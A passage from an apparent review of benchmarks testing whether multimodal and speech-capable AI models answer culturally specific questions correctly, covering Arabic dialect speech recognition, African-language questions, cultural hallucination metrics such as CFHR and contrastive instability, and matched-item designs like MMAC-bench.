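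Other evidence does suggest a weak link between sound and image in some models. People tend to match the invented word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a pointed one. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) reports that three open-weight omni models failed to match the spoken words to the shapes, although they rated the shapes alone almost as people do. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched them perfectly, perhaps because it recognised the famous pair. This task depends on how a word sounds, so the results may not apply to a question about embroidery, where the model needs to understand what the word means.

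Transcription errors in a cascade can also introduce a false cultural clue. One ImageEval question asks about the purpose of a sailing boat shown "in the picture" (*fi ṣ-ṣūra* in Arabic), which Whisper-1 transcribed as *fi Sūriyā*, "in Syria". The error would do little harm here, because the answer options are sailing, trade and fishing. If the user had asked about a gift or a greeting, it might have led the VLM to apply Syrian customs.

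The final test set replaced the synthetic voices with recordings of people. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 96.1%. In MSA, the cascade of Chirp-3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 92.0% to 77.8%. Replacing Chirp-3 with another recogniser, Cohere-transcribe, raised the score to 87.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions in both cases, so the recogniser alone accounted for the difference of almost 10 points. The results do not include a direct MSA test on the human recordings, so they do not show whether the direct route or the cascade works better with real voices.

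AlDahoul and Zaki attribute the difficulty with direct MSA input to the language's complex word forms and to sounds such as emphatic consonants. But Chirp-3 handled the same synthetic recordings well, so the models that did badly may have been trained on too little Arabic speech.

Most of the published examples are questions about visible things, such as a teapot's material or the purpose of umbrellas in a market, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a system can give advice that fits local custom.

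### Separating language from cultural knowledge

*Afri-MCQA* focuses more on local culture and investigates why models fail. It contains about 7,500 question–answer pairs in 15 African languages from 12 countries. Native speakers living in those countries chose the pictures, wrote the questions in their own language and in English, and recorded themselves reading both versions aloud. Each question is therefore available as text and speech in both languages, except that Sesotho and Zulu have no English recordings. The paper lists one annotator per language, so the speech results for each language appear to be based on one person's voice.

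The table shows the percentage of open-ended answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct when the prompt did not name the country.

| Model | Typed English | Spoken English | Typed African language | Spoken African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 | 43.9 | 37.1 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 19.3 | 15.6 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 12.5 | 14.1 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 11.6 | 17.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
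| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 9.5 | 15.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The near-zero scores came from the open-weight models. The *Afri-MCQA* abstract in the conference proceedings attributes them to "models" in general, but Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered about a third of the spoken questions in African languages.

Switching languages lowered the open-weight models' scores much more than switching from typed to spoken questions. Most models scored higher on spoken English than on typed English. The spoken results leave out two languages, so they do not prove that speech helps, but accented English speech was clearly not the main obstacle.

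One published result looks wrong. When the prompt named the country, Gemini's score on spoken questions in African languages rose from 32.1% to 66.1%, far above its 38.4% on the typed versions. Naming the country changed its other three scores by less than two points. The 32.1% figure is safer to rely on.

To separate language skill from cultural knowledge, the researchers ran control tests that require little or no knowledge of African culture. Of the two written controls, AfriXNLI tests whether models can identify how two sentences relate logically, and AfriMMLU tests general knowledge. The next table shows how many percentage points each model lost when the language changed from English to an African one. The last column is for the multiple-choice version of *Afri-MCQA*.

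| Model | Loss on AfriXNLI | Loss on AfriMMLU | Loss on Afri-MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 46.8 | 37.7 | 18.5 |

The paper calls the losses on the two controls language gaps and the loss on its own questions a cultural gap. Because the language gaps are larger, it concludes that language understanding is the main limitation. The controls show that the open-weight models have serious trouble with the languages. But the last column also measures the effect of changing the language, so it cannot show how much cultural knowledge a model lacks.

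The losses on the cultural questions are also smaller partly because the models' English scores were closer to chance. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got 49.8% of the multiple-choice questions right in English, and random guessing would get 25%. Its score in African languages was 31.3%, which left little room for a larger drop.

The English scores better indicate missing cultural knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on AfriMMLU in English, so its English was evidently good. Yet it gave correct open-ended answers to only 37.6% of the typed English questions about African pictures. It must often have failed to recognise what was in the picture or to recall the local fact, although a strict judge may also have rejected some acceptable answers. Knowledge and recognition therefore appear to be larger problems than language for Gemini, while the smaller models have both kinds of problem.

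For speech, the researchers asked the models to identify the language and to transcribe it. The usual measure of transcription is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words actually spoken. The word error rate (WER) can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add any number of words. On the African recordings, every model except Gemini had a WER of at least 85%, and some exceeded 100%. The Qwen models identified the language correctly in only 2–4% of cases, which is worse than random guessing among the 15 languages. A model that misses nearly every word cannot use any cultural knowledge it has, so for such models the spoken test mainly measures speech recognition.

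### Dialects and transcripts

Most Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) for writing and formal occasions and a dialect at home. They are therefore likely to speak to a phone in dialect, which speech recognisers handle less well. *Arab Voices* (2026) compared 14 models on several varieties of Arabic. The table shows the word error rate (WER), in percent, for a large speech recogniser and an omni model.

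| Variety | omniASR-LLM-7B | Qwen3-Omni-30B |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| Lebanese | 21.6 | 27.1 |
| Jordanian | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| Egyptian | 34.8 | 68.6 |
| Palestinian | 45.6 | 47.2 |

The two systems perform about equally well on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), but Qwen3-Omni has nearly twice the error rate on Egyptian Arabic. A test that uses only MSA would not detect this difference. AlDahoul and Zaki report results for English and MSA, so their figures do not show how well the systems would serve someone who speaks a dialect.

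The rankings also depend on the recordings. *SHAMS* (2026), a benchmark of Levantine Arabic, includes Jordanian speech from two collections. Whisper v3 had a WER of 53.8% on one and 27.4% on the other, while Gemini had 19.4% and 22.2%. A single figure for "Jordanian" could make Whisper look reasonably good or almost unusable, depending on which collection was used.

WER can also exaggerate the loss of meaning, because dialects have no single standard spelling. A recogniser may write a Lebanese word in its MSA form, which counts as an error even if any reader would understand it. *Sada-ASR* (2026) describes an Arabic recogniser that had the lowest overall error rates in a comparison with eleven other systems. It did worse than one of them on Lebanese, mostly because it wrote Lebanese words in MSA forms and followed the speech less literally.

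For a cultural question, such a transcript may preserve what the speaker wants to know but remove the evidence that the speaker is Lebanese. Even if the recogniser spells *ʿēsh* correctly, the VLM might not be able to tell whether it means bread or rice, because the spelling is the same for both. A cascade could reduce this loss by passing on a dialect label with the transcript ("speaker probably Egyptian"), if the recogniser can identify the dialect reliably.

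### Using accent to choose a culture

These benchmarks do not test whether a model would apply Egyptian customs because the user sounds Egyptian. *NADI 2026* (2026), a shared task on Arabic speech, includes subtasks on identifying a speaker's dialect and working out what the speaker wants, but it scores the two separately. *JEEM* (2025) has 10,890 question–answer pairs in four Arabic dialects about pictures, but the pairs are written, not spoken. The pictures are also grouped by dialect, so a model could assume that the dialect and the picture always belong to the same country without lowering its score.

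The closest evidence comes from VoxSafeBench, which tests speech models on safety, fairness and privacy. According to a summary in Astrobobo's *Speech Models Fail Safety Tests That Text Passes* (2026), models recognise social norms in text but fail to apply them when the relevant cue is in the voice or background sound. Current models may therefore use accent too little rather than too much. Given what VoxSafeBench covers, this is only indirect evidence about gifts and table manners.

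A direct test would keep the picture and the wording fixed and change only the speaker. An Egyptian, a Moroccan and a Qatari could each read aloud the same Modern Standard Arabic question about a photo of a gift that their customs treat differently. If the model's advice changed with the voice, accent would be influencing its choice of culture. A second set of questions would name the host's country. The advice should then be the same for every speaker, and any change would be an error.

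A speaker's accent is a good guide to what their words mean, but a model should rely on it much less to decide whose customs apply, because it reflects where someone learned to speak rather than where they are now or whom they are visiting. People also need advice most when customs are unfamiliar, which is often when they are away from home. If an Egyptian in Doha asks about the *ʿēsh* on a Qatari family's tray, the accent correctly suggests that the word means bread, but the model should base any advice about table manners on the hosts' customs.

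A speaker's accent can sometimes help a model interpret a vague question. Someone at home in Cairo who asks one in Egyptian Arabic probably wants an answer for Egypt, and a model that ignored the dialect might give an American one instead. But accent can also reveal an ethnic or regional background that the speaker didn't choose to mention, and it is a poor guide to religion in a country such as Lebanon, where Christians and Muslims share a dialect.

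## When cultural expectation overrides the image

Knowing a culture can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Suppose a user photographs a decorative lantern hanging among snow, baubles and evergreen branches, and asks what the decoration is for. A model that associates such lanterns with Ramadan might rely on that association and call it a Ramadan decoration, even though the objects around it suggest Christmas.

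Here the model is misled by its training rather than by a visible flag or landmark, and the picture contains the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### Why a model may disregard the picture

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open-weight VLMs on pictures that contradict an expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For each model, they kept a picture only if the model gave the expected answer when it saw no image, which shows that the model held the expectation. On the main set of pictures, the models then preferred the answer that the image supported in 64% to 82% of cases, and the expected answer in the rest.

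The researchers describe the balance between image and expectation with a formula:

log-odds(image wins) = a log τ − bπ + c

Here τ is the clarity of the image, which falls with added blur or noise, and π is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer without an image. The values of a, b and c were estimated separately for each model. Both a and b were positive for all eleven models, although b was uncertain for Gemma-3-12B, so models tended to do better when the image was clear and worse when their expectation was strong. But clarity and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation, so they are poor predictors of whether a model will get a particular photograph right.

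The object that contradicted the expectation was the deciding part of the image. Blurring the eagle pushed most models towards the parrot, while greying out an equally large area elsewhere had almost no effect. Strengthening the image's influence was harder. In each model, the researchers identified 20 heads (units within the attention parts of its layers) that carry the image's answer into the output. Disabling them reversed 2% to 25% of the decisions in which the model had followed the image, but amplifying them corrected only 12% to 33% of those in which it had followed the expectation instead. Cropping the image to the object made results worse for seven of nine models, so a user who zooms in on the odd detail may not get a better answer.

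These pictures don't concern local customs, but the same thing plausibly happens with the lantern, because a few baubles have to outweigh a strong association and may be hard to see in a dim phone photo.

### One true statement and two plausible false ones

M²CQA, the benchmark in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, applies the idea to the Middle East and North Africa. It has 9,990 items from 17 countries, each with a picture, one true statement about it and two false statements that would be believable in the region. Two pictures show similar lanterns, one in a street decorated for Ramadan and the other in the snow. The statements are that the lantern represents Ramadan celebrations, Christmas Eve or Diwali, and which one is true depends on the picture.

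The researchers built the items in five steps:

1. They searched the web for openly licensed images, using country-specific queries in 12 categories such as food, clothing, religion and transport.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote a multiple-choice question for each image, with one correct option and two plausible wrong ones.
3. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to answer each question without the image. The researchers discarded the questions that both got right.
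4. GPT-4.1 turned each remaining option into a statement. For a picture of a *khanjar*, a traditional dagger, the false statements call it a ceremonial sword for dances and a hunting knife.
5. A translation system produced versions in MSA, and GPT-4.1 produced Egyptian and Levantine ones.

Step 3 removes many items that can be answered correctly from general expectation, so the rest are more likely to require the picture. It doesn't show, however, that a model expects either of the false statements. Vankadaru and DuTell checked this for every picture and every model, but M²CQA has no equivalent check.

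People reviewed about 15% of the items. Two annotators almost always agreed on whether a statement required the image, but they agreed only 77.5% of the time on whether the image supported it. That figure measures how often the annotators agreed with each other, not with GPT-4.1's labels. Still, it suggests that some labels are debatable, and small differences between models that score above 90% may mean little.

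### Two ways to count the errors

Because a model judges the statements separately, it can accept all three or none. The counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR) looks only at items whose true statement the model accepted. It is the share of those items in which the model also accepted at least one false statement:

CFHR = (A₊ − A_all) / A₊

A₊ is the share of all items for which the model accepted the true statement, and A_all is the share for which it labelled all three statements correctly.

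Contrastive instability (CI), which ImageEval uses to rank systems, covers more items. Among items with at least one correct label, it is the share that are not fully correct:

CI = 1 − N_consistent / N_partial

N_partial counts the items with at least one correct label and N_consistent those with three. For both measures, lower is better.

Suppose a model answers ten items as follows.

| The model's answers | Items | True statement accepted? | At least one label correct? | All three correct? |
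|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the true statement | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts the true statement and one false one | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejects the true statement and accepts one false one | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Rejects the true statement and accepts both false ones | 1 | No | No | No |

The model accepted the true statement in seven items, and in two of those it also accepted a false one, so its CFHR is 2/7, or 29%. Nine items have at least one correct label and four of those are not fully correct, so its CI is 4/9, or 44%.

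The third row of the table is the clearest example of the lantern error. The model rejects the true statement, "Christmas Eve", accepts "Ramadan celebrations" and correctly rejects "Diwali". CFHR ignores this item because it counts only cases where the model accepts both the true statement and an incompatible one about the same picture. The researchers chose this rule because a model that rejects the true statement may lack the relevant knowledge, which is a different fault from hallucination. But the rule also excludes cases where a model has knowledge of both festivals but answers from cultural expectation instead of the picture.

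CI does count the lantern error, but a small improvement by the model can make the score worse. If the model corrected one label in the item where it got everything wrong, its CI would rise from 4/9 to 5/10.

### Results in English and Arabic

The table shows results in percent when the models answered only "true" or "false". Fanar-Oryx and AIN are Qwen-based models further trained on Arabic language and culture. The dialect figures average the Egyptian and Levantine results, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

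| Model | English, true accepted | English, CFHR | MSA, true accepted | MSA, CFHR | Dialect, true accepted | Dialect, CFHR | Dialect, all three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93 | 10 | 88 | 14 | 88 | 17 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94 | 19 | 93 | 30 | 93 | 32 | 63 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 94 | 12 | 74 | 14 | 71 | 15 | 60 |
| AIN | 93 | 14 | 95 | 55 | 97 | 79 | 20 |

Although the pictures are the same in every language, CFHR rose for all four models when the statements were in MSA and rose again in the dialects. The increase from MSA to dialect was only one to three points, except for AIN. Larger models generally had lower rates, although Gemma 3 improved little beyond its middle size.

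Fanar-Oryx shows why a low CFHR can mislead. In the dialects, its CFHR was less than half of Gemma's, but it labelled slightly fewer items fully correctly because it rejected 29% of the true statements. AIN had the opposite problem, accepting 97% of the true statements in dialect but also 62% of the false ones. A model that answered "true" to everything would have a CFHR of 100%, and AIN was not far from that. A general tendency to answer "true" may explain its score better than cultural expectations about Ramadan or daggers.

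Accuracy on the false statements gives nearly the same information as CFHR, which the researchers argue reveals failures that ordinary accuracy hides. Their claim holds only when CFHR is compared with accuracy on the true statements. If a model rejects a share r of the false statements and its errors are independent, its CFHR should be 1 − r². Gemma-3-27B rejected 81% of them in MSA, which predicts a CFHR of 34%, and the actual rate was 30%. As with the picture pairs in NormViz-Bench, much of the apparent jump, here from a 19% error rate to a 30% hallucination rate, comes from requiring several correct labels at once.

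Every false statement in M²CQA is meant to be plausible, so the test cannot tie the errors to culture. It would also need false statements that are out of place in the region. If a model accepted "Thanksgiving" for the lantern as readily as "Ramadan", cultural expectation would not be the cause.

Translation may account for some of the increase in Arabic. Arabic speakers rated 100 translated questions in each variety, with averages of 4.36 to 4.66 out of 5. But they mainly judged the questions rather than the answer options, which contain the few words that make one statement true and the others false.

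### Reasoning before or after the answer

*Once Correct, Still Wrong* also compares two longer prompts with the plain true/false one. Asking for an answer followed by evidence lowered CFHR in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. AIN's CFHR in dialect fell from 79% to 43%. The model writes the evidence after its answer, so any benefit must come from reading the instruction. Some of the reduction also comes from models becoming more likely to reject any statement, true or false. Fanar-Oryx's CFHR in dialect fell from 15% to 11%, but it rejected so many more true statements that its share of fully correct items dropped from about 60% to 53%.

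Asking models to reason before answering raised CFHR in MSA from 14% to 34% for Fanar-Oryx and from 55% to 66% for AIN, compared with the plain prompt. But Gemma-3-27B's rate fell in all three language settings and Qwen's changed by no more than two points, which doesn't fit the abstract's claim that reasoning first "consistently" increases hallucination. The scoring also counts any answer in the wrong format as an error, which could penalise a model that reasons at length and never states its verdict in the required form.

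The researchers' main example is the statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in a chicken biryani. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "true" when it had to answer first. When it reasoned first, it identified the star anise in the image but answered "false", on the grounds that the spice is more typical of South and East Asian food. The researchers present this as background knowledge overriding the image. However, the statement makes claims about both Middle Eastern cooking and the picture, and the model was right to check both. Because the model rejected a statement labelled true, the item is also excluded from CFHR, so the example cannot explain why that rate rose.

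Hoque and Hossain (2026) provide better evidence for the effect of order in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, where models had to pick the one true statement out of three. Making Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer before explaining changed 39 of 500 answers, correcting 29 and making 8 correct answers wrong. InternVL2 also improved, and unfinished answers explained only part of the difference. These models were prompted to reason, whereas GPT-5 is trained to. GPT-5 was misled less by added flags when it reasoned more, so the advice to answer first may not apply to models trained to reason.

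### ImageEval's hallucination track

ImageEval 2026, the competition that also tested spoken questions, has a hallucination track in English and MSA that uses the same item format as M²CQA. The track's 1,000-item test set covers only 13 of the 18 countries in the training data and omits Egypt.

The best entries reached a CI of 0.029 in English and 0.036 in MSA, meaning they labelled 971 and 964 items fully correctly. The second and third English entries made only four and six more errors than the winner, too few to establish a reliable order. Hoque and Hossain's third-placed score of 0.035 was also the lowest of their ten submissions. When they retrained that system with three other random seeds, it averaged about 0.041.

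These numbers look far better than the M²CQA results, but the task was easier. Participants knew that exactly one statement was true, and they could build this into their systems. Pasa and colleagues, who entered as the team alkhder, work out what follows:

- If the system picks the right statement, all three labels are correct.
- If it picks a wrong one, it mislabels that statement and the true one, but the remaining false statement still has the correct label.

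Such a system never accepts a false statement together with the true one, so its CFHR is zero however often it is wrong. Every item has at least one correct label, so N_partial is the number of items, and CI equals one minus accuracy. A system that picked correctly on seven of the ten items above would have a CFHR of 0/7 and a CI of 3/10. Pasa and colleagues report that every entry on both leaderboards had a CFHR of zero. The answer format produces these zeros, so they are not evidence that the systems had stopped hallucinating.

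The format hides errors that are visible in the results of the organisers' baseline, a much smaller model. On an earlier set of English items, the baseline accepted 94% of the true statements but labelled only 68.4% of items fully correctly, which implies a CFHR of about 27%. A model may also break the rule even when the prompt states it. AlDahoul and Zaki used a prompt that allowed only one "true" per item, yet Gemma 4 12B had a CFHR of 1.7% in English and 5.6% in MSA on the development items, so it must sometimes have marked two or more statements true.

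Pasa and colleagues' system, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored each statement separately and then compared all three. In one of their examples, which shows a dish of rice and meat, the correct statement, "Middle Eastern cuisine", got a separate score of 5.12 and the false "Indian cuisine" got 4.62. The scores are log-odds, so the model favoured "true" over "false" by roughly 170 to 1 for the correct statement and 100 to 1 for the false one. It would have labelled both statements true if asked about each separately. The competition counts the item as a success because the comparison ranked the correct statement first.

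### Stereotypes and bad labels among the errors

Pasa and colleagues describe a similar success with patterned rugs at a gathering in Lebanon. The culturally expected statement is that guests sit on the rugs, and the model judged it plausible on its own. When the model compared the statements, it chose the correct one, that the rugs are decoration, in both languages. Rugs can serve both purposes, so a model could reasonably accept both statements.

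A clearer error involves a picture from Iraq of soldiers around a wounded person. The true statement is that they are giving medical help, but the system answered in both languages that they were in combat. Pasa and colleagues call this a scene stereotype. The stereotype may be about soldiers rather than about Iraq, and the only way to find out is to test the system on similar pictures from other countries.

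A mistranslation caused an apparently cultural error on a picture of a foot-washing ritual in Syria. The system recognised the ritual in English but chose "baptism" in MSA. The true statement had been mistranslated into Arabic as a reference to "strange religious rituals". With no accurate description to choose from, the system picked another rite that involves water. The official score still counts this as a failure to understand the picture.

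It is hard to say how many of the other MSA errors have the same cause. The system got 52 items right only in English and 7 only in MSA, with the same pictures and correct answers. Bad translations probably explain some of the 52, but the team also tuned its prompts only on English. AlDahoul and Zaki's entry, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored only 0.6 points lower in MSA than in English, so most of the Arabic statements must be good enough for a strong model.

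Many of the remaining errors have little to do with culture. Hoque and Hossain sorted the 35 errors their best system made, and one of the two researchers counted 16 about the purpose of a scene or activity, 10 about identifying an object or place, and 9 about materials or other visible properties. The system mistook a quartz countertop for marble and a train station for an airport. It also mistook a film set for a real battlefield, although the picture apparently gave no way to tell.

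### From three statements to an open answer

The track shows that strong systems can usually pick the right description of an everyday Arab scene when it appears beside two wrong ones, even though the wrong ones are meant to be tempting. A user who asks "What is this lantern for?" gives the model no descriptions to choose from. The model has to produce "Christmas" itself, and if its first answer is "Ramadan", it can't use the rule that only one statement is true to correct it. Pasa and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly apply to open-ended answers.

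A user might instead ask, "Is this for Ramadan?" That resembles the separate judgements in M²CQA, where a model could answer yes to both Ramadan and Christmas. M²CQA's error rates are a better guide for such questions than the competition's.

The competition leaderboards also combine results for pictures that contradict cultural expectation with results for pictures that agree with it. If only 50 of the 1,000 pictures were contradictory, the winner's 29 errors could include more than half of those 50. Some items can be answered without the picture, such as one that asks whether baklava is a layered pastry, a meat dish or a cold drink.

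The nearest evidence on open answers comes from Vankadaru and DuTell. On three LLaVA models, the answer their scoring method favoured matched the model's free answer in about nine out of ten cases. Those models followed expectation over the image for about a quarter of the contradictory pictures, so the error would often appear in free answers too. However, the models are old and the pictures were deliberately strange. A Christmas lantern in Beirut is much less strange than an eagle on a pirate, which could make the expectation weaker, but the picture also has fewer signs that the expectation is wrong.

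## What text-only and image–text benchmarks cannot detect

Suppose someone in a shop photographs a green hat and asks aloud, "Can I give this to a male friend?" The gift could offend a Chinese man but not a Saudi one, as in He and colleagues' example. The answer therefore depends on three things, written as answer = f(object, question, culture). The model has to recognize the green hat, understand the spoken question and work out the friend's culture before it can apply the right custom. Most benchmarks remove the need for at least one of these steps, so a high score doesn't show that the model can do all of them.

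### What the wording gives away

The question "May I give a Chinese man a green hat?" specifies both the object and the culture, so the model only has to recall the custom. A model could answer it correctly and still mistake a green hat in a photo for a blue one, or assume that a friend is American when the question doesn't mention China. The question is also typed, so the model doesn't have to understand speech.

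For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people from 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions about daily life, such as what preschool children there commonly eat as a snack. They had removed questions that apply to only one country. They then asked models the same questions, changing only the country named. The snack is the answer, so there is no object for the model to recognise. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options come from other countries' answers, so a mistake shows which country's custom the model picked.

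Naming the country in a question did not always produce an answer that fit that country. When asked in Korean, GPT-4 scored 31.63 percentage points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, and reviewers often found South Korean customs in its wrong answers about North Korea.

*NormAd* (2024) gives models different amounts of written help: the country, the country and a relevant value, or a rule of thumb. One version of OLMo 7B had an F1 of 0.46 with the country, 0.56 with the country and value, and 0.74 with the rule. It was apparently better at applying a stated rule than at recalling one from the country's name. GPT-3.5 did not fit this pattern, scoring 0.33, 0.50 and 0.36. These models are old, but the design is useful because it separates recalling a custom from applying it.

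*CulturalBench* (2024) has 1,696 questions on 17 topics, and five people checked each one. The best model in the original comparison, OpenAI's o1, answered 61.4% correctly. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model could recognise the subjects of the questions in a photograph.

### What the picture gives away

Image questions test recognition, but the picture often also determines which culture the question is about. In *CVQA*, local contributors supplied more than 10,000 questions about pictures from 30 countries. A question about a custom has one correct answer, based on the custom where the picture comes from. Some questions don't need cultural knowledge, such as one that asks what colour T-shirt the youngest person in a group is wearing.

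*CVQA* tested whether naming the country in the prompt helps. Across six open models, it changed average accuracy on the English questions by at most 2.8 points, and four of the six did slightly worse. The paper concludes that location information has no significant effect. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because the pictures already revealed the country, the answers didn't depend on it, or these older models couldn't use the information.

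For CulturalVQA, Awal and colleagues told question writers to aim for questions that are easy for people from the culture and hard for outsiders. One question is about the famous event where people often eat the dish shown in the image. The answer is Oktoberfest, regardless of who is asking.

For *SEA-VQA*, Urailertprasert, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 pictures of Southeast Asian traditions, along with each tradition's name, description and country, and had it write questions that don't mention the culture. One question, about a picture of a Thai festival, is why people bring sand to temples. The tested model has to recognise the festival from the picture, but it never has to choose between the culture in the picture and another one.

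*WorldCuisines* (2024) does add a second culture, but only as a distraction. Models must name a pictured dish when given no location, a helpful one or a misleading one. In one example, the user mentions lunch at a Korean restaurant before showing a picture of eggs Benedict. The correct answer is still "eggs Benedict", so a model that ignored every mention of a place would not be misled. But ignoring the place would be a serious fault if the user asked whether to tip.

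In *MMAC*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) focused on the form of the question. Their MMAC-bench, first released with *MMA-ASIA* (October 2025), has about 8,000 different questions, with 500 text questions and 500 picture questions for each of eight Asian countries. Counting every translation and spoken version separately, it has 27,000 questions in ten languages.

Each picture question has matching text and spoken forms. For example, one picture question shows West Lake in Hangzhou and asks about local delicacies in the city where the attraction is. The text form names West Lake instead of showing it. In the spoken form, a voice, usually synthetic, reads the text form aloud, and the model gets no picture. All three forms use the same written answer options. The guidelines encouraged writers to look for things unique to their own country, and the correct answers belong to a particular place.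 The correct answer about Hangzhou's delicacies would be the same if the question were asked on behalf of a Korean user.

The table compares the designs. Its last column lists what the researchers changed while keeping the rest of an item the same.

| Benchmark | Object | Culture | What changes between matched items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Named in words, or is itself the answer | Named | The country and the language |
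| *NormAd* | Described in words | Named, or replaced by a rule | The amount of help |
| *CulturalBench* | Described in words | Set by the question | Nothing |
| *CVQA* | Shown | Set by the picture, sometimes also named | The language, and whether the prompt names the country |
| CulturalVQA | Shown | Set by the picture | Whether the model sees the picture |
| *WorldCuisines* | Shown | Mentioned, but irrelevant to the dish's name | The mention of a place |
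| MMAC-bench | Shown or named | Set by the object | The language, and whether the question uses a picture, text or speech |

### Fifty pairs of countries

Testing whether a model chooses the right culture requires using the same object and question for two cultures with different correct answers. A hypothetical test could use 50 photographs of possible gifts, each acceptable in either country A or country B but not both. For each photograph, the model would answer "May I give this to my host?" once for a host in A and once for a host in B, making 100 items in 50 pairs. The table shows how three hypothetical models would score.

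| Model | Items correct | Pairs with both items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives country A's answer | 50% | 0% |
| Knows both customs for 25 gifts and gets both wrong for the other 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses "yes" or "no" at random | About 50% | About 25% |

All three models get the same share of items correct, which is the usual score. But the model that always gives country A's answer never adapts to the host, while the one with correct information about half the gifts adapts correctly for that half.

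If a model gets a share *a* of the items right, its pair score can lie anywhere from 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to *a*. The pair score can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 50% when item accuracy is 50%, but only from 80% to 90% when item accuracy is 90%. Scoring by pair matters most for models in the middle of the range, where many published cultural scores fall.

Separate scores for each country would also expose the model that always answers for A, since it would score 100% for A and 0% for B. But a model that had learned nothing about B and fell back on A's customs would get the same scores. The pair score also can't distinguish these two causes. GPT-4's South Korean answers to questions about North Korea could have either one.

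A prompt could separate the causes by stating both countries' customs and asking the model to pick the one that fits the host. A model that still gave country A's answer would be choosing the wrong culture, not lacking knowledge, because the prompt had supplied it. *NormAd*'s rule-of-thumb prompts come close to this, but they don't make the model choose between two countries' rules.

### Four controls

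A pair score shows that something went wrong but not always where. Testers can learn more by changing one part of the input at a time.

If a model does almost as well without the picture, on f(–, question, culture), the picture was unnecessary. Awal and colleagues gave GPT-4 their questions without pictures, then added either the country or the names of things that Google Lens, an image-search tool, had found in the picture. Both additions helped, but GPT-4 did much better with the picture itself. Brazil was a partial exception because the Lens labels worked exceptionally well there, apparently because many of its questions needed only a rough idea of what the picture showed. Tests without pictures should therefore report results by country as well as an average.

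For MMAC-bench, human annotators tried to answer the picture questions without the pictures, and the teams revised or discarded any that the annotators could answer. A model may pick up hints that a person misses, so this check doesn't replace testing the models without the pictures.

One control changes only the object. If a blue hat replaces the green one, and the question and the Chinese friend stay the same, the answer should change. This catches a model that has learned to warn against any gift for someone in China, which a blind test might miss if most of the items are taboos. The NormViz picture pairs use this control.

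A **culture swap** keeps the photograph of the green hat but makes the friend Saudi instead of Chinese, and the answer should change again. The taboo test by He and colleagues does this in text, and BLEnD does something similar with questions about daily life. Testers also need swaps that leave the answer unchanged, such as asking about the bright red funeral dress in China and then in Japan. Otherwise, a model could score well by changing its advice whenever the country changes.

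Testers can name Saudi Arabia or only hint at it, for instance with an earlier remark about visiting a friend in Riyadh. A model that answers correctly only when the prompt names the country has probably learned the custom but fails to infer from the hint that it applies.

Asking a question aloud instead of in writing should not change the answer, because only the form of the question has changed. The spoken version should use the same words and keep the picture. Otherwise, any drop in accuracy could come from the different wording or the missing picture rather than from the switch to speech.

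### What the matched versions in MMAC-bench reveal

MMAC-bench lets researchers compare showing a model a picture of an object with naming it, and typing a question with speaking it. The table shows accuracy on the English versions, averaged from the published scores for the eight countries. Some questions have more than one correct option, and the model must pick exactly the right set. In the last column, an answer counts only if the model also explains it correctly.

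| Model | Picture | Object named in text | Same text, spoken | Picture, explanation also correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 62.9 | 49.8 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.8 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 39.5 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 28.1 |

Naming the object instead of showing it raised accuracy by 3.5 to 7 points. GPT-4o still got 37% of the questions wrong when given the name, so failure to recognize the object explains only some of its errors. Speech lowered accuracy more than pictures did for GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 13 points when questions were spoken instead of written, although the voices were mostly synthetic and the answer options remained in writing.

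Zheng and colleagues report that models do best on text, worse on pictures and worst on speech. Part of that comparison uses the separate set of text-only questions, which may be easier or harder than the picture questions. The matched versions in the table avoid this problem.

The team also examined cases where Qwen2.5-VL-32B recognised a picture but then reasoned badly. In one, it identified a statue of the Chinese general Guan Yu but gave the wrong name for a general he had killed. The researchers had the model describe the picture, then removed the picture and let it continue from its description. This corrected 77 of 200 answers that the model had got right in text but wrong with the picture. Some answers might have changed on any second attempt, but the result fits the earlier evidence that models often recall facts better from a name than from a picture.

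To find out whether missing knowledge or poor reasoning caused the errors, the researchers took difficult questions that a model had answered wrongly and broke them into single facts. For Claude Sonnet 4 in English, 62.1% of these cases involved a mistake about at least one of the facts. In another 35.3%, it got the facts right and then answered the full question correctly after working through them. In only 2.6% did it get all the facts right and still fail. Missing knowledge was therefore the larger problem, but answering in one go also made Claude miss questions for which it knew the facts.

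#### Correct answers with wrong explanations

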